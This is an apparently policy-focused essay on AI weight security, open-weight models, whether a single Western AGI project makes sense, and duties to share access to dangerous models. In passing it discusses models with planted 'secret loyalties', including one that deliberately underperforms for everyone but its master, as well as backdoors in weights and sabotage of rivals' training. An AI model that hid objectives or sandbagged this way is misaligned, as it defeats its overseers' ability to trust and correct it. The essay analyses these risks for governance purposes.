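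Hendrycks and colleagues also think that too much security could provoke an attack. They expect that if one country came close to an AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps by secretly corrupting the AI's training or, in an extreme case, bombing the data centres. The threat of sabotage should deter countries from seeking such dominance. The authors call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and compare it to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each remained vulnerable to retaliation.

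Deterrence of this kind requires countries to know what their rivals are building. If a government cannot tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial data centre, it may fail to act in time or attack the wrong target. Hendrycks and colleagues think spying is easy now, since at most companies it requires only an undisclosed flaw in an iPhone or in the messaging program Slack. They also want countries to allow inspections, so that governments do not have to depend on spies.

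One of their suggestions could increase the risk from insiders. They propose that companies could announce that they have hidden backdoors in their weights, so that a thief could not trust a stolen model. A false announcement might deter some thieves with little effort. But a real backdoor known to only a few employees could give those employees secret control over the model, which is very close to the secret loyalty that Forethought fears.

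In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) treat the right level of security as an open question. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to build the capacity to halt dangerous AI development worldwide. They think weight theft would significantly increase proliferation and make international coordination harder, and they ask how developers can reach SL5. But they also ask whether any kinds of security could be harmful because they restrict what countries can see of each other's projects, and which kinds those are.

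Deterrence by sabotage requires security to stay within a narrow range. According to Barnett and Scher, projects must be secure enough to keep models from terrorists, but open enough for other countries to see their progress and disrupt them. They doubt that this would remain stable. Leading projects are easy to notice today because training requires many thousands of advanced chips, but that could change. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of misuse under this arrangement as low but the risk of war as high.

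Part of the answer may be that copying a model requires moving far more data than reporting on it. A cap on outgoing data can force a thief to spend months extracting terabytes of weights, while a spy can send out a page of test results in seconds. Such a cap protects the model but barely reduces what rivals can learn about it. An isolated network with heavily vetted staff blocks both thief and spy, so rivals learn less unless the developer discloses its progress or accepts inspections. *AI Security Priorities* suggests that strong protection could even help, because hardware that controls where the weights are could support promises between countries about how they use a model.

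### When theft would disperse power

Theft disperses power when the new holder can use the model to resist the original holder and would not soon have had an equal model anyway. The clearest case is when one country is several years ahead and a rival country with enough computing power to run the model at scale steals the weights. Neither country could then easily dominate the other. An insider who published the weights would spread power further, provided the model helps defenders at least as much as attackers. A model that finds software flaws might meet this condition if defenders can repair the flaws quickly.

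When a stolen copy does not protect anyone from the original holder, the theft just adds a second danger. A second group that can make a biological weapon does not reduce the danger from the first, and a criminal with a hacking model does not stop a government from using its own. A foreign state's copy does little to protect people whose own leaders are abusing a model. If a rival would have caught up in four months, a theft after three months ends the developer's exclusive access only one month early, but the thief may keep a copy without safeguards forever.

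## One developer, several developers or open weights

Theft adds a holder of the weights without the developer's consent, but governments and companies can also decide how many holders there should be. That decision is separate from how well each holder protects its weights. A country could merge all its leading AI work into one poorly protected project, or it could have five competing companies that all meet SL5.

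| | Weak security | Strong security |
|---|---|---|
| One developer | Exclusive access until a thief takes a copy | Exclusive access until the developer shares the model or a foreign rival catches up |
| Several developers | Rivals limit one another, but a thief can choose the easiest target | Rivals limit one another, and few thefts succeed |
| Open weights | Anyone can download the model, so nobody needs to steal it | Security protects only models that the developer has not yet published |

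### The security case for a single project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a well-known case for a government project in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He cites a security expert who thought that China would probably obtain the weights of an AGI if it made stealing them its top priority, even if the company had done everything it could on its own to protect them. The expert thought that getting the probability below 10% would more or less require a government project. Aschenbrenner argues that only a government can threaten leakers with prison, vet staff intensively and draw on the National Security Agency's knowledge of foreign hackers. He adds that companies have a reason to do too little about security, because a company that accepts a 10% slowdown may lose its place in the market, although the country would benefit if every company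 accepted the same delay.

The estimate comes from one unnamed expert and describes the companies in 2024, when they were much less secure than they are today. The argument also supports government powers more than a merger. A government can vet the staff of five companies, as it does with defence contractors, and a rule that slowed all of them equally would remove the competitive reason to neglect security.

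A merger might still have advantages, which Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson consider in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, perhaps fewer models to protect, and more money than any one company. But it would also be a more valuable target, so foreign states might attack it harder, and earlier, before its defences were ready. Some weaknesses depend on the number of employees and buildings rather than the number of projects, so a single project that grew much larger than the companies it replaced could be easier to break into.

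Forethought concludes that a single project's weights would be harder to steal but that thieves would try harder, and it does not know which effect would be larger. It expects a merger to protect better against weaker thieves, such as criminals and small states, than against China, which is highly capable and would have the most to gain. China was also the country Aschenbrenner was most worried about.

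A critic in an online discussion of the analysis replied that several projects are only as secure as the weakest one, and that more projects mean more people who could leak secrets or spy. Suppose three developers have equally good models, and a thief has an independent 10% chance of stealing each one. The chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. A single project would be safer unless the extra attacks it attracted raised its risk above 27%.

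If the three risks are instead 2%, 2% and 30%, the chance of at least one theft is about 33%, nearly all of it due to the careless company. Reducing that company's risk to 5% lowers the total to about 9%. The critic is right about the weakest project, but a strictly enforced minimum security standard could solve much of the problem without a merger. The weakest company may also have a weaker model, so a thief would get less.

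### The power of a single project

Forethought is more confident that a merger would concentrate power. Competing companies have a strong incentive to sell better models sooner, to more people and for less money. A single project would not have that incentive, so everyone else would have worse AI. A secret loyalty would also be easier to hide, because fewer outsiders would have the expertise to find one and no competitor would have a commercial reason to look.

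A single project would probably also be closer to the government. Any leading developer will have to work with the US government, but five companies would have to share the president's attention. A single project would get more of that attention and more of the state's resources, and the project and the government would become less independent of each other. Some writers add that people behave well partly because they depend on others with similar power. A project that no longer needed customers or allies would lose that reason to behave well, even if its founders had good intentions.

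Careful design could reduce these dangers. For example, the project might only train and test models, while many companies adapted them and competed to sell them. The law could forbid the project to lobby politicians or invest in the media. But the project would still be a monopoly, and its leaders or the government could later abandon these rules. By contrast, a company with competitors has to sell good models to survive, whatever its leaders would prefer. Forethought had not seen any design that seemed nearly strong enough to control a project that already had enormous power.

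Supporters of a merger also expect it to make racing less dangerous. Combining all American companies' chips could give the United States a longer lead over China, allowing it to slow down when safety required. However, China might merge its own projects in response, or try to delay the American one by blockading Taiwan. A single project could also be more bureaucratic and less inventive. A government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China might find it politically hard to use its lead for a pause. A merger would certainly reduce racing between American companies, but so could regulation, and competition has some safety benefits because it encourages companies to examine one another's systems.

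Forethought therefore found it very unclear whether a merger would be good or bad overall, but guessed that it would be bad because it would concentrate power. It said this guess could be wrong if only a single project could be secure enough, or if governments failed to regulate a race between several. It could also be wrong if the risk of AI takeover or of extremely destructive weapons spreading outweighed the risk from concentrated power. Hadshar and Davidson doubted this last possibility but had not modelled it. They acknowledged that they put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which is lower than many others do.

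That probability could decide whether a merger is a good idea, even for people who agree on its effects. Suppose a merger reduces the risk of an AI takeover by a tenth but adds three percentage points to the risk of a coup, and that both outcomes are equally bad. For someone who puts the takeover risk at 8%, the merger removes 0.8 points of takeover risk and adds three points of coup risk, so it is a bad idea. For someone who puts it at 50%, the merger removes five points and is worthwhile. Forethought would dispute the example, because it doubts that a merger would reduce the takeover risk much.

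The critic thought that either kind of risk might be larger. He was less concerned about the loss of access, since capabilities mostly spread anyway and people could wait a few more years for them. The authors replied that they were worried about a large imbalance of power, which could have permanent effects even if it was short, and not about people getting the benefits of AI a little late. Theirs is the better argument if a few years is long enough to seize power, but it matters much less otherwise.

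### How rivals limit one another

When several developers guard their weights, each can keep them perfectly secure and still lose exclusive access to a capability within months, because competitors build similar models. OpenAI came close to Anthropic's Mythos Preview on one test of hacking ability in about four months, without needing Anthropic's weights. A company that keeps its best model to itself risks losing customers to a competitor that sells its own. If the company tries to use the model against the public, competitors have similar models that can help the public resist. Their engineers also understand the technology well enough to recognise suspicious behaviour in a competitor's product.

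This protection works only if the people under threat can use the rival's model. An equally capable model that runs only on another company's isolated network does little for a court or parliament unless that company agrees to help. Companies also don't learn what their competitors do internally just by competing with them, so rivalry protects people best when companies have to disclose what their unreleased models can do.

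Rising costs could reduce the number of rivals. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) estimate that the cost of leading models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. Forethought replies that higher costs favour fewer developers, but not necessarily just one. If revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of training it, two developers can split the revenue and still cover their costs. By the same reasoning, if revenue is *R* and training costs *C*, up to *R*/*C* developers of equal size can cover their costs.

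Suppose revenue across the industry is now six times the cost of training a model, enough to support six developers. If costs triple every year while revenue only doubles, revenue can support four developers after one year, two after two years and one after three. If revenue grows as fast as costs, it can still support six. This calculation leaves out price competition, which reduces the revenue developers share, and antitrust law, which puts pressure on monopolies. It also ignores that a company such as Google can fund its AI from other businesses.

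Automated research could make even a four-month lead impossible for competitors to recover from. Forethought is very concerned about this, but thinks outside oversight and a duty to share slightly weaker models could keep the lead under control.

Rivals might also cooperate. If three companies had the only leading models and agreed to keep them for internal use, they would have exclusive access as a group. Outsiders might struggle to tell such an agreement from a responsible one, since a joint pause or a common rule on releases also requires competitors to coordinate. Companies can also act alike without an agreement. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each withheld their strongest hacking functions from the public, so a customer refused by one could not simply go to another.

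Finally, most of these rivals are subject to the same government. After the US interventions of June 2026, a foreign hospital that had switched from Anthropic to OpenAI would still have depended on the US government for access to the newest models. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that access to leading models is a privilege that the producing country can withdraw within days, even from its allies. They report that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run such models, so most countries cannot train a replacement.

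Competition between American companies is a better defence against a chief executive than against a president. It still helps somewhat against a president, who would need several companies to cooperate, and any one of them could refuse or warn the public. With a single project, the president would have only one set of leaders to persuade or replace.

### The letter of July 2026

Open weights spread control of AI more widely than rivalry between developers does, because anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without permission from a company or government. US policy on open weights became a public dispute in July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the model performed nearly as well as the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. US officials were considering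 action against Chinese open-weight models, and much of the technology industry objected in a joint letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

The letter's signatories argue that open weights let small businesses, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without training their own or paying for the most expensive ones. They say customers can also keep their data to themselves and avoid depending on one supplier, while competition between many developers spreads gains from AI that might otherwise go to a few companies. They acknowledge "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of weights once they release them, and modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They add that closed models can also fail in ways outsiders cannot detect,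 and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. The signatories ask the government to avoid premature restrictions and to give startups and researchers more computing power.

Accounts of who signed the letter differ, mainly because companies kept joining. The letter is dated Friday 24 July. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta backed it, but Axios reports that Google and OpenAI at first abstained, then signed over the weekend. PPC Land counted 77 organisations, while eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests* (2026) reported more than 50 on 28 July. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reports 235 by 2 August and credits Microsoft with organising the effort. A later copy on Microsoft's website lists about 270 names, including Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, but not Anthropic. That copy still has the original date, which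 makes it look as if everyone listed signed on the first day.

Signing the letter did not oblige anyone to publish a model, and Google and OpenAI still keep their strongest models closed. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* points out that many signatories have a business interest in open models, which Microsoft and Google offer through their own services. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic had pressed for restrictions on Chinese competitors. If the report is correct, OpenAI publicly defended open weights while privately seeking to restrict some of them.

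### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei answered on 27 July in a post published by Anthropic. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States and use it for permanent military superiority or extreme repression. He considers it irrelevant whether such a model has open weights, and thinks the most dangerous one might be trained in secret for the Chinese army and security services. He also fears that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. Open-weight models may increase this risk, he wrote, but forbidding American businesses to use them would not help, because few attackers would be legitimate American businesses.

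He proposed three measures instead:

- keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China,
- acting against large-scale distillation,
- mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed.

The tests would have to be global to work, and Amodei thinks China might agree to some cooperation because it is also at risk from biological weapons.

Amodei agrees with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition for at least some uses. He disagrees that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. In biology he expects them to help attackers more, because a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while producing and distributing a defence takes years. He wants tests before release to settle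 such questions.

The two sides are partly talking about different models. The signatories' case for competition is convincing for a model that helps a factory plan its work, and Amodei accepts most of it. His objection applies to models that could help cause a catastrophe, and the letter offers little evidence that those models would help defenders more than attackers. But his reply also has a gap, because neither of the dangers he describes is an American company or government abusing exclusive access to a model. His chip policy would also lengthen the American lead over China, which would give American developers, as a group, more time with abilities that nobody else can match.

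Events in cybersecurity support both sides. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* identifies the Chinese model that Hugging Face used against OpenAI's agents in July as GLM-5.2. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stopped one attack can stop many more. A critic named Papadatos replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. In October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers got the newer GLM-5.3 to write working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model worked from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. This is an example of attackers moving faster than defenders, although browser makers could respond by delivering fixes sooner.

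For now, policy has moved closer to what the signatories wanted. In August, the White House told companies that open-weight models would be exempt from its voluntary testing programme, contrary to Amodei's proposal to test open and closed models alike, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. By November, officials were considering the milder step of requiring American companies to disclose their use of Chinese models (AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026)).

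### Where demand goes, and why release is permanent

Even people who worry about open weights may doubt that restrictions would work. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that if governments restrict access without offering a supervised alternative, people will turn to unapproved tools or foreign providers, so authorities will see less of what happens without making it much safer. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, similarly warned that frightening the large cloud companies away from Chinese models would drive startups to "sketchier providers", as reported in The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*.

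Gomes gives mostly indirect evidence. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% said they suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisation had prohibited. Both cases show people evading rules, but neither concerns restrictions on model weights or shows how many people obeyed.

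Demand can also only move to models that exist. People can download a banned model from another country if it is already online, but if a developer never publishes its strongest model, they have to use a weaker one. The argument is therefore strong against banning published models but much weaker against withholding new ones. Gomes would prefer wide distribution combined with safeguards built into the chips that run the models, but older chips without these safeguards would remain in use.

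A developer can still publish a model it has withheld, but open-weight models have "no undo button", as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary*. They propose that developers open models in stages, as evidence accumulates that each can be released safely. The permanence of publication protects users from orders like the one that suspended Fable 5, but it also means that nobody can correct the mistake if a dangerous ability is discovered only afterward. Waiting for evidence of safety also has a drawback, because the developer keeps exclusive access in the meantime.

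Open weights also do not distribute computing power. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), so running it takes far more than an ordinary computer. Gomes cites research that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered specialised AI chips. A university elsewhere may be free to download the largest models but unable to run them, and even a well-equipped university could not run as many copies at once as a leading developer can.

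### How far open models trail

Open weights can end a developer's exclusive access only once an open model is as good as the developer's own. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which that model would have matched the leading closed one. It counted a match if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of simulated repetitions of the comparison. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the lag rose to six months.

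Epoch AI's later estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones cover particular fields, and they are longer. In October, it found a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity. The British government's AI Security Institute had measured a slightly shorter one over the summer, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched closed models from February on short hacking tasks but only a model from the previous November on long simulated attacks. The institute had found a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. A different index of general ability gave a lag of 3.4 months in June, according to yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026).

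| Measure | Date in 2026 | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Epoch AI) | January to May | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| General ability (yaroslavvb) | June | 3.4 months |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | June | 4 months |
| Long simulated attacks (AISI) | June | Just under 7 months |
| Visual reasoning about furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | September | About 7 months |
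| Cybersecurity (Epoch AI) | October | 6 to 7 months |

The real gap may be wider than four months. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers concentrate on the public ones. One informal comparison found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make it nearly eight months. Epoch AI also has no scores for unreleased models. If a developer uses a model internally for two months before releasing it, and an open model matches it four months after release, the developer's staff will have had the model six months before the public can download an equivalent.

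Even when the lag is short, the leader keeps an advantage. When GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index used by yaroslavvb, it equalled a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was already at 60. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, calls this "perpetual catch-up". Each ability becomes widely available after some months, but by then the leader has newer ones. This is enough to prevent a lasting monopoly on a particular hacking technique, but it does not stop someone who can seize power with the newest model before the others catch up.

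An average score can also hide the fact that a model lacks the most dangerous ability entirely. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a test of Kimi K3 by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. On 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing, which is the most serious outcome. The best closed models did so for about 20 of the flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models. The testers had switched off the closed models' filters, so the results show what the developers of those models could do with them, not what ordinary customers could. One complete attack is still alarming, because Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks and anyone can now run the model.

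A sudden jump in capability also lengthens the time a developer has exclusive access to that capability. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cybersecurity when Anthropic announced it in April. If open models stay six to seven months behind that trend, they will match it 13 to 14 months after the announcement, in May or June 2027. They may well match it sooner if their developers also make a sudden jump. AISI cautions that its measurements cannot predict whether open models will repeat such recent advances. A four-month average is therefore a poor guide to how long one developer will be the only one with an unusually dangerous model.

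The lag also depends on companies continuing to publish their weights. Most of the strongest open models come from a few Chinese developers, which could stop for commercial reasons or on their government's orders. They would have the most reason to stop when a model became valuable as a weapon, and mandatory tests like those Amodei proposes might prevent its publication anyway. An open model with the most dangerous abilities might therefore never arrive. If one did, it would end the leader's exclusive access by giving the same abilities to every terrorist group that could run it. A second developer that guarded its weights would end the leader's exclusive access without that danger, as long as the two stayed independent and neither fell far behind.

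## Obligations to share access to secured models

When people most need a second developer with an equal model, there may not be one. A government could instead require the developer that has the model to let others use it while the weights stay guarded, since people can use a model without holding its weights. Forethought recommends that developers share their strongest capabilities with several independent groups, and that governments require this through procurement contracts, regulation or law. Such a requirement would balance tighter security with wider access, which the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI don't do.

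### Who should be able to use a dangerous ability

In its proposal, Forethought weighs the risk of a coup, which is easier when only one person or group can use a dangerous ability, against that of proliferation to terrorists or hostile states, which is more likely when many people can use it. In the table, the "very high" rating is Forethought's, and the others are reasoned judgements.

| Who can use the ability | Risk of a coup | Risk of proliferation |
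|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Low, if no insider can remove the safeguards | Low, if the weights are secure |
| One actor | Very high | Low, if the weights are secure |
| Several trusted actors | Much lower, if they are independent of one another | Somewhat higher, because there are more people to bribe or hack |
| Everyone | Low | High, if the ability helps attackers more than defenders |

When nobody is supposed to have access to a capability, a chief executive who can order a version of the model without the safeguards has exclusive access to it. Forethought therefore considers it essential that nobody can get around the safeguards in this case. It also thinks that developers can give the public most capabilities with negligible risk, so these choices arise for only a few of them.

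For those few, its advice depends on the ability:

| Ability | Who should have access |
|---|---|
| Designing weapons | Very few people, with several government bodies overseeing the work |
| Hacking | People who secure critical systems, especially in AI companies and the armed forces, and others later |
| AI research | The developer's employees and outside auditors |
| Political and other strategy | The public, or at least staff, board members, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments |

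Auditors need access to a model's AI research ability because a developer might otherwise plant a secret loyalty too sophisticated for anyone else to detect. Defenders who use a hacking model need supervision because they could exploit the flaws they find instead of reporting them. Forethought suggests that several people oversee this work so that no one is the only person who knows about an important flaw. Within an AI company, it would also exclude executives and late-stage training staff from the defenders, because they are well placed to insert a secret loyalty.

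A single general-purpose model may have all four abilities, so the advice works only if filters can separate them. In 2026, developers separated hacking from ordinary programming fairly well, though they also blocked some harmless requests. Strategy would be harder to separate. Forethought acknowledges that some steps towards a coup look much like legal activities such as lobbying, and a filter that checks one conversation at a time may not detect the difference.

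### A public service and a programme for vetted users

The simplest way to share a model is to sell access over the internet. Users can ask it anything the filters allow, and the developer keeps nearly all of its control over the model. The developer can monitor and block users, update the safeguards, or withdraw the model, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes. The main new dangers are distillation and, as Solaiman and colleagues note, stolen access keys, neither of which gives a thief the weights.

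Filters on a public service reserve a model's most dangerous abilities for the developer. A programme for vetted users, such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing, can share those abilities. The developer checks each organisation, gives it an account with fewer filters and can close the account at any time. An intruder who takes over such an account, or a disloyal employee, can use the abilities until somebody notices. The accounts also make distillation more dangerous, because a company that could not copy a model's hacking skills from the filtered public version might be able to copy them from the answers a vetted user receives.

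People given access to a secured model may also learn sensitive information about its developer. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that outside specialists who test models could leak details of a company's defences or unintentionally carry know-how from one developer to another. Secure document transfer systems, confidentiality agreements and physical safeguards reduce these risks, but some companies have no staff experienced in setting them up. Özcan and colleagues suggest giving vetted researchers a sandbox, an isolated environment in which they can experiment with a model without taking it away.

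Even the isolated network in the SL5 draft would allow this kind of sharing. The draft places the weights in enclaves, sealed sections of the network that are each within a single building. According to Thiergart and colleagues, programs elsewhere on the network can send the model questions through a controlled interface without reaching the weights. An auditor or a legislator's technical adviser could therefore use the model from a terminal on the developer's premises. This arrangement would suit a few dozen visitors but not thousands of hospitals, and the developer would decide who was admitted.

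### A guarded copy on protected hardware

A hospital or ministry may want to run a model in its own building, so that its data never leaves and the service doesn't depend on an internet connection. An ordinary copy of the model would give it custody of the weights. Confidential computing is meant to avoid this by hiding the weights from the machine's owner.

The developer sends the weights in encrypted form. The recipient's processor has a protected area that the rest of the machine cannot read. When the machine starts, the hardware produces a signed statement of which software is running in that area, a step called attestation. If the statement matches what the developer expects, the developer releases the key, and the weights are decrypted only inside the protected area. Questions and answers pass through narrow channels, which can also be encrypted so that the developer doesn't see their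 contents.

*AI Security Priorities* reports that OpenAI is working on such systems with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon. The agenda's expert participants ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among the areas of AI security they considered. Some of its authors disclose that they work for companies that sell related security services, although RAND had independent reviewers check the recommendations. The agenda acknowledges a substantial gap between demonstrations and working products. There is no common standard for attestation, and developers lack tools for monitoring a model without breaking the confidentiality promised to its users.

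The developer's power to withdraw access depends on how the machine is designed. If the machine needs a new key every week, the developer can end access within a week by refusing to send one, and a government could do the same by ordering the developer to refuse. If the machine never needs another key, neither can cut off the recipient, even if the recipient is misusing the model. A compromise would be a long period, perhaps a year, during which nobody could cut off a recipient such as a hospital without a court order.

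Giving a recipient a guarded copy of a model creates a new route to theft, because the machine holding the weights now stands in the recipient's building. *CloakLM* (2026), a study of how to hide weights in the memory of AI chips, notes that someone with physical access to the hardware may still be able to recover them, even when confidential computing is switched on. *AI Security Priorities* warns that existing protected areas were not built to survive a long attack by a highly capable adversary. It proposes a dedicated, tamper-resistant device for storing and running weights, which engineers still have to develop. For now, a guarded copy is a reasonable arrangement with a hospital that has no wish to steal the model, but a poor one with a foreign government whose intelligence service could spend months attacking the machine.

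### A second custodian

A second custodian, such as a national laboratory, an allied government or another company, holds its own copy of the weights and can run the model without asking the developer. It could retrain the model, remove its safeguards and keep using it even if the developer failed or the developer's government ordered the service to stop. The developer could sue over misuse but could not switch the copy off.

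Giving a separate custodian a copy of the weights is the strongest protection against a developer that abuses its control, but it also creates the most serious new route to theft, because thieves can attack whichever site is weaker. The SL5 draft allows weight enclaves in several buildings, but they must not be connected directly by a network, and large transfers between them must travel on encrypted physical media. These rules were written for one organisation with several sites. A custodian under separate management would need guards, vetted staff and isolated machines of the same standard, and someone would have to check that it had them.

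Özcan and colleagues describe a lighter version in which researchers with suitable credentials download the weights under strict conditions, as they already do with sensitive medical data from collections such as UK Biobank. That could work for moderately dangerous models. For the strongest models, giving copies to hundreds of universities would come close to an open release, because a single leak would be enough to make the weights public.

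Frequent small losses from sharing accounts may well be preferable to a rare, permanent loss from sharing copies of the weights. Suppose 200 organisations have accounts, and each has an independent 0.5% chance per year of losing control of its account to an intruder. The chance of at least one such loss in a year is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. If five custodians hold copies instead, each with a 2% annual chance of theft, the chance of at least one theft is about 10%. However, the developer can close a hijacked account in hours or days, whereas nobody can recall stolen weights.

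### A model that finds software flaws

Suppose a developer has a model that finds software flaws far better than any rival's, guards the weights well, and expects competitors to need a year to catch up. The developer could keep the model to itself, share it with its own government, give accounts to a mixed group of vetted defenders, or publish the weights. The mixed group would include software makers, power companies, hospitals, small security firms, independent researchers and public bodies from more than one country. The ratings below are reasoned judgements, not measurements.

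| Who can use the model | Theft of the weights | Misuse | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer alone | Low | Low from outsiders, but hard to detect from leaders | Very high |
| The developer and one government | Low with an account, moderate with a second copy | Moderate, mainly spying and attacks on other countries | High at home, very high towards other countries |
| Vetted defenders | Low to moderate, because they have accounts and not copies | Moderate, because some may exploit what they find | Moderate, and lower as they repair flaws |
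| Everyone | No longer an issue | High until repairs catch up | Low for this ability, though computing power stays unequal |

Giving one government access to a company's model is a limited safeguard. The government could stop the company's leaders from using the model against the public, and the company could refuse to help with an unlawful government operation. But the two could also work together, and an intelligence agency may prefer to keep a flaw secret in order to exploit it. Government access has support in the industry. According to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), OpenAI proposed to the White House in October 2025 that the US government should have its own infrastructure for running leading models in defence and intelligence work.

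The mixed group reduces the developer's power without anyone having to fight back, because the developer can no longer exploit a flaw once a defender has repaired it. Suppose the model can find 1,000 flaws in important software, and the developer has secretly found 900 of them. If the defenders find and repair a random half of the 1,000, the developer is left with about 450. If they have so little computing power that they find only a tenth, it keeps about 810. The true figures would depend on whether both sides find the same flaws. Both probably find the easy ones, which favours the defenders, but the developer may keep the hardest to itself.

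Publishing the weights would help many more defenders. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that open weights also let people in poorer regions adapt models they could not otherwise use, but adds that these benefits alone don't determine whether a developer should publish a particular model. But in this example, attackers would get the model on the same day as defenders, and writing an attack usually takes less time than updating every hospital's computers.

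The mixed group is therefore the best of the four at the start, and access should widen as repairs progress and rivals catch up. That conclusion depends on the developer's year-long lead. If a competitor were a month away, the developer could gain little by keeping the model to itself, and a long vetting process would hardly be worthwhile. The conclusion also depends on what the model can do. Software makers can fix a flaw once they know about it, but vetted biologists with a model that designs viruses could not make the public immune in the same way. For such a model, sharing oversight may be more useful than sharing access.

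### Whether a right to access would mean much

A developer could comply with an obligation to share access without giving up any power, for example by choosing recipients who will never oppose it. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *how should we update on ai enabled coups post mythos*, praises Glasswing as a precedent for strengthening defenders first. But it objects that the programme let Anthropic decide, without agreed criteria, which infrastructure deserves protection and who deserves trust. The post also expects anyone planning a coup to try to pressure, recruit or infiltrate whoever controls access.

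The categories of recipient should be written into law, because letting the government choose who gets access would only move that power from the developer to officials, who reportedly approved OpenAI's customers one by one in June 2026. The categories might include any operator of a water system above a certain size, the main opposition party and a fixed number of independent researchers. The developer could refuse an applicant only for stated security reasons, and the applicant could appeal to a body that neither the company nor the head of state controls. Anyone plotting to seize power would then have to corrupt several institutions. An appeal might outlast the developer's lead, so some places should be reserved for organisations that have passed the checks in advance.

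A developer might also share a weaker model than the one its leaders use. Under Forethought's standard, trusted groups should have the same access as executives and the head of state. Attestation could help enforce this because it can prove which software is running, and Anthropic has already built a way to check that an answer comes from a particular set of weights. Neither method can show whether the company has a better model it hasn't mentioned. The duty to share therefore has to come with a duty to disclose internal models, and outsiders need a way to check the disclosure.

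Forethought points out that identical weights might not be enough either, because a model with a secret loyalty could deliberately perform worse for everyone except its master. Only an audit for hidden objectives might catch this, and such audits are still at an early stage.

Scarce computing power could also make the right of access nearly useless, though less visibly, as it does for people who may download an open-weight model but cannot afford to run it. Forethought raises this concern about shared models when one group controls most of the computing power needed to get the best results. A developer that divided 5% of its capacity equally among 200 organisations and kept the rest would have 19 times as much as all of them together and 3,800 times as much as each one.

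A law could define the right to access as an amount of computing power instead of a number of accounts. Recipients with their own chips could add to that amount by running guarded copies of the model. They may also need less computing power than the developer to find software flaws, since a power company has to search only its own systems, whereas someone seeking power over a whole country has to search many. That difference matters much less in weapons design or AI research, where the group with the most computing power may succeed first. As a fallback, Forethought proposes letting trusted groups monitor any powerful ability they don't have access to, using saved records of how others use it. The records would at least show them if a leader was devoting a large part of the company's capacity to a private project.

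Finally, the people who share access to a model may all answer to one person. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* reports that a recent executive order gives parts of the US government privileged access to leading models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners, and that legislatures often lack both access to the models and the capacity to use them. A law that required companies to share only with the executive branch would take exclusive access away from a company's chief executive but could give it to a president, who already commands the armed forces.

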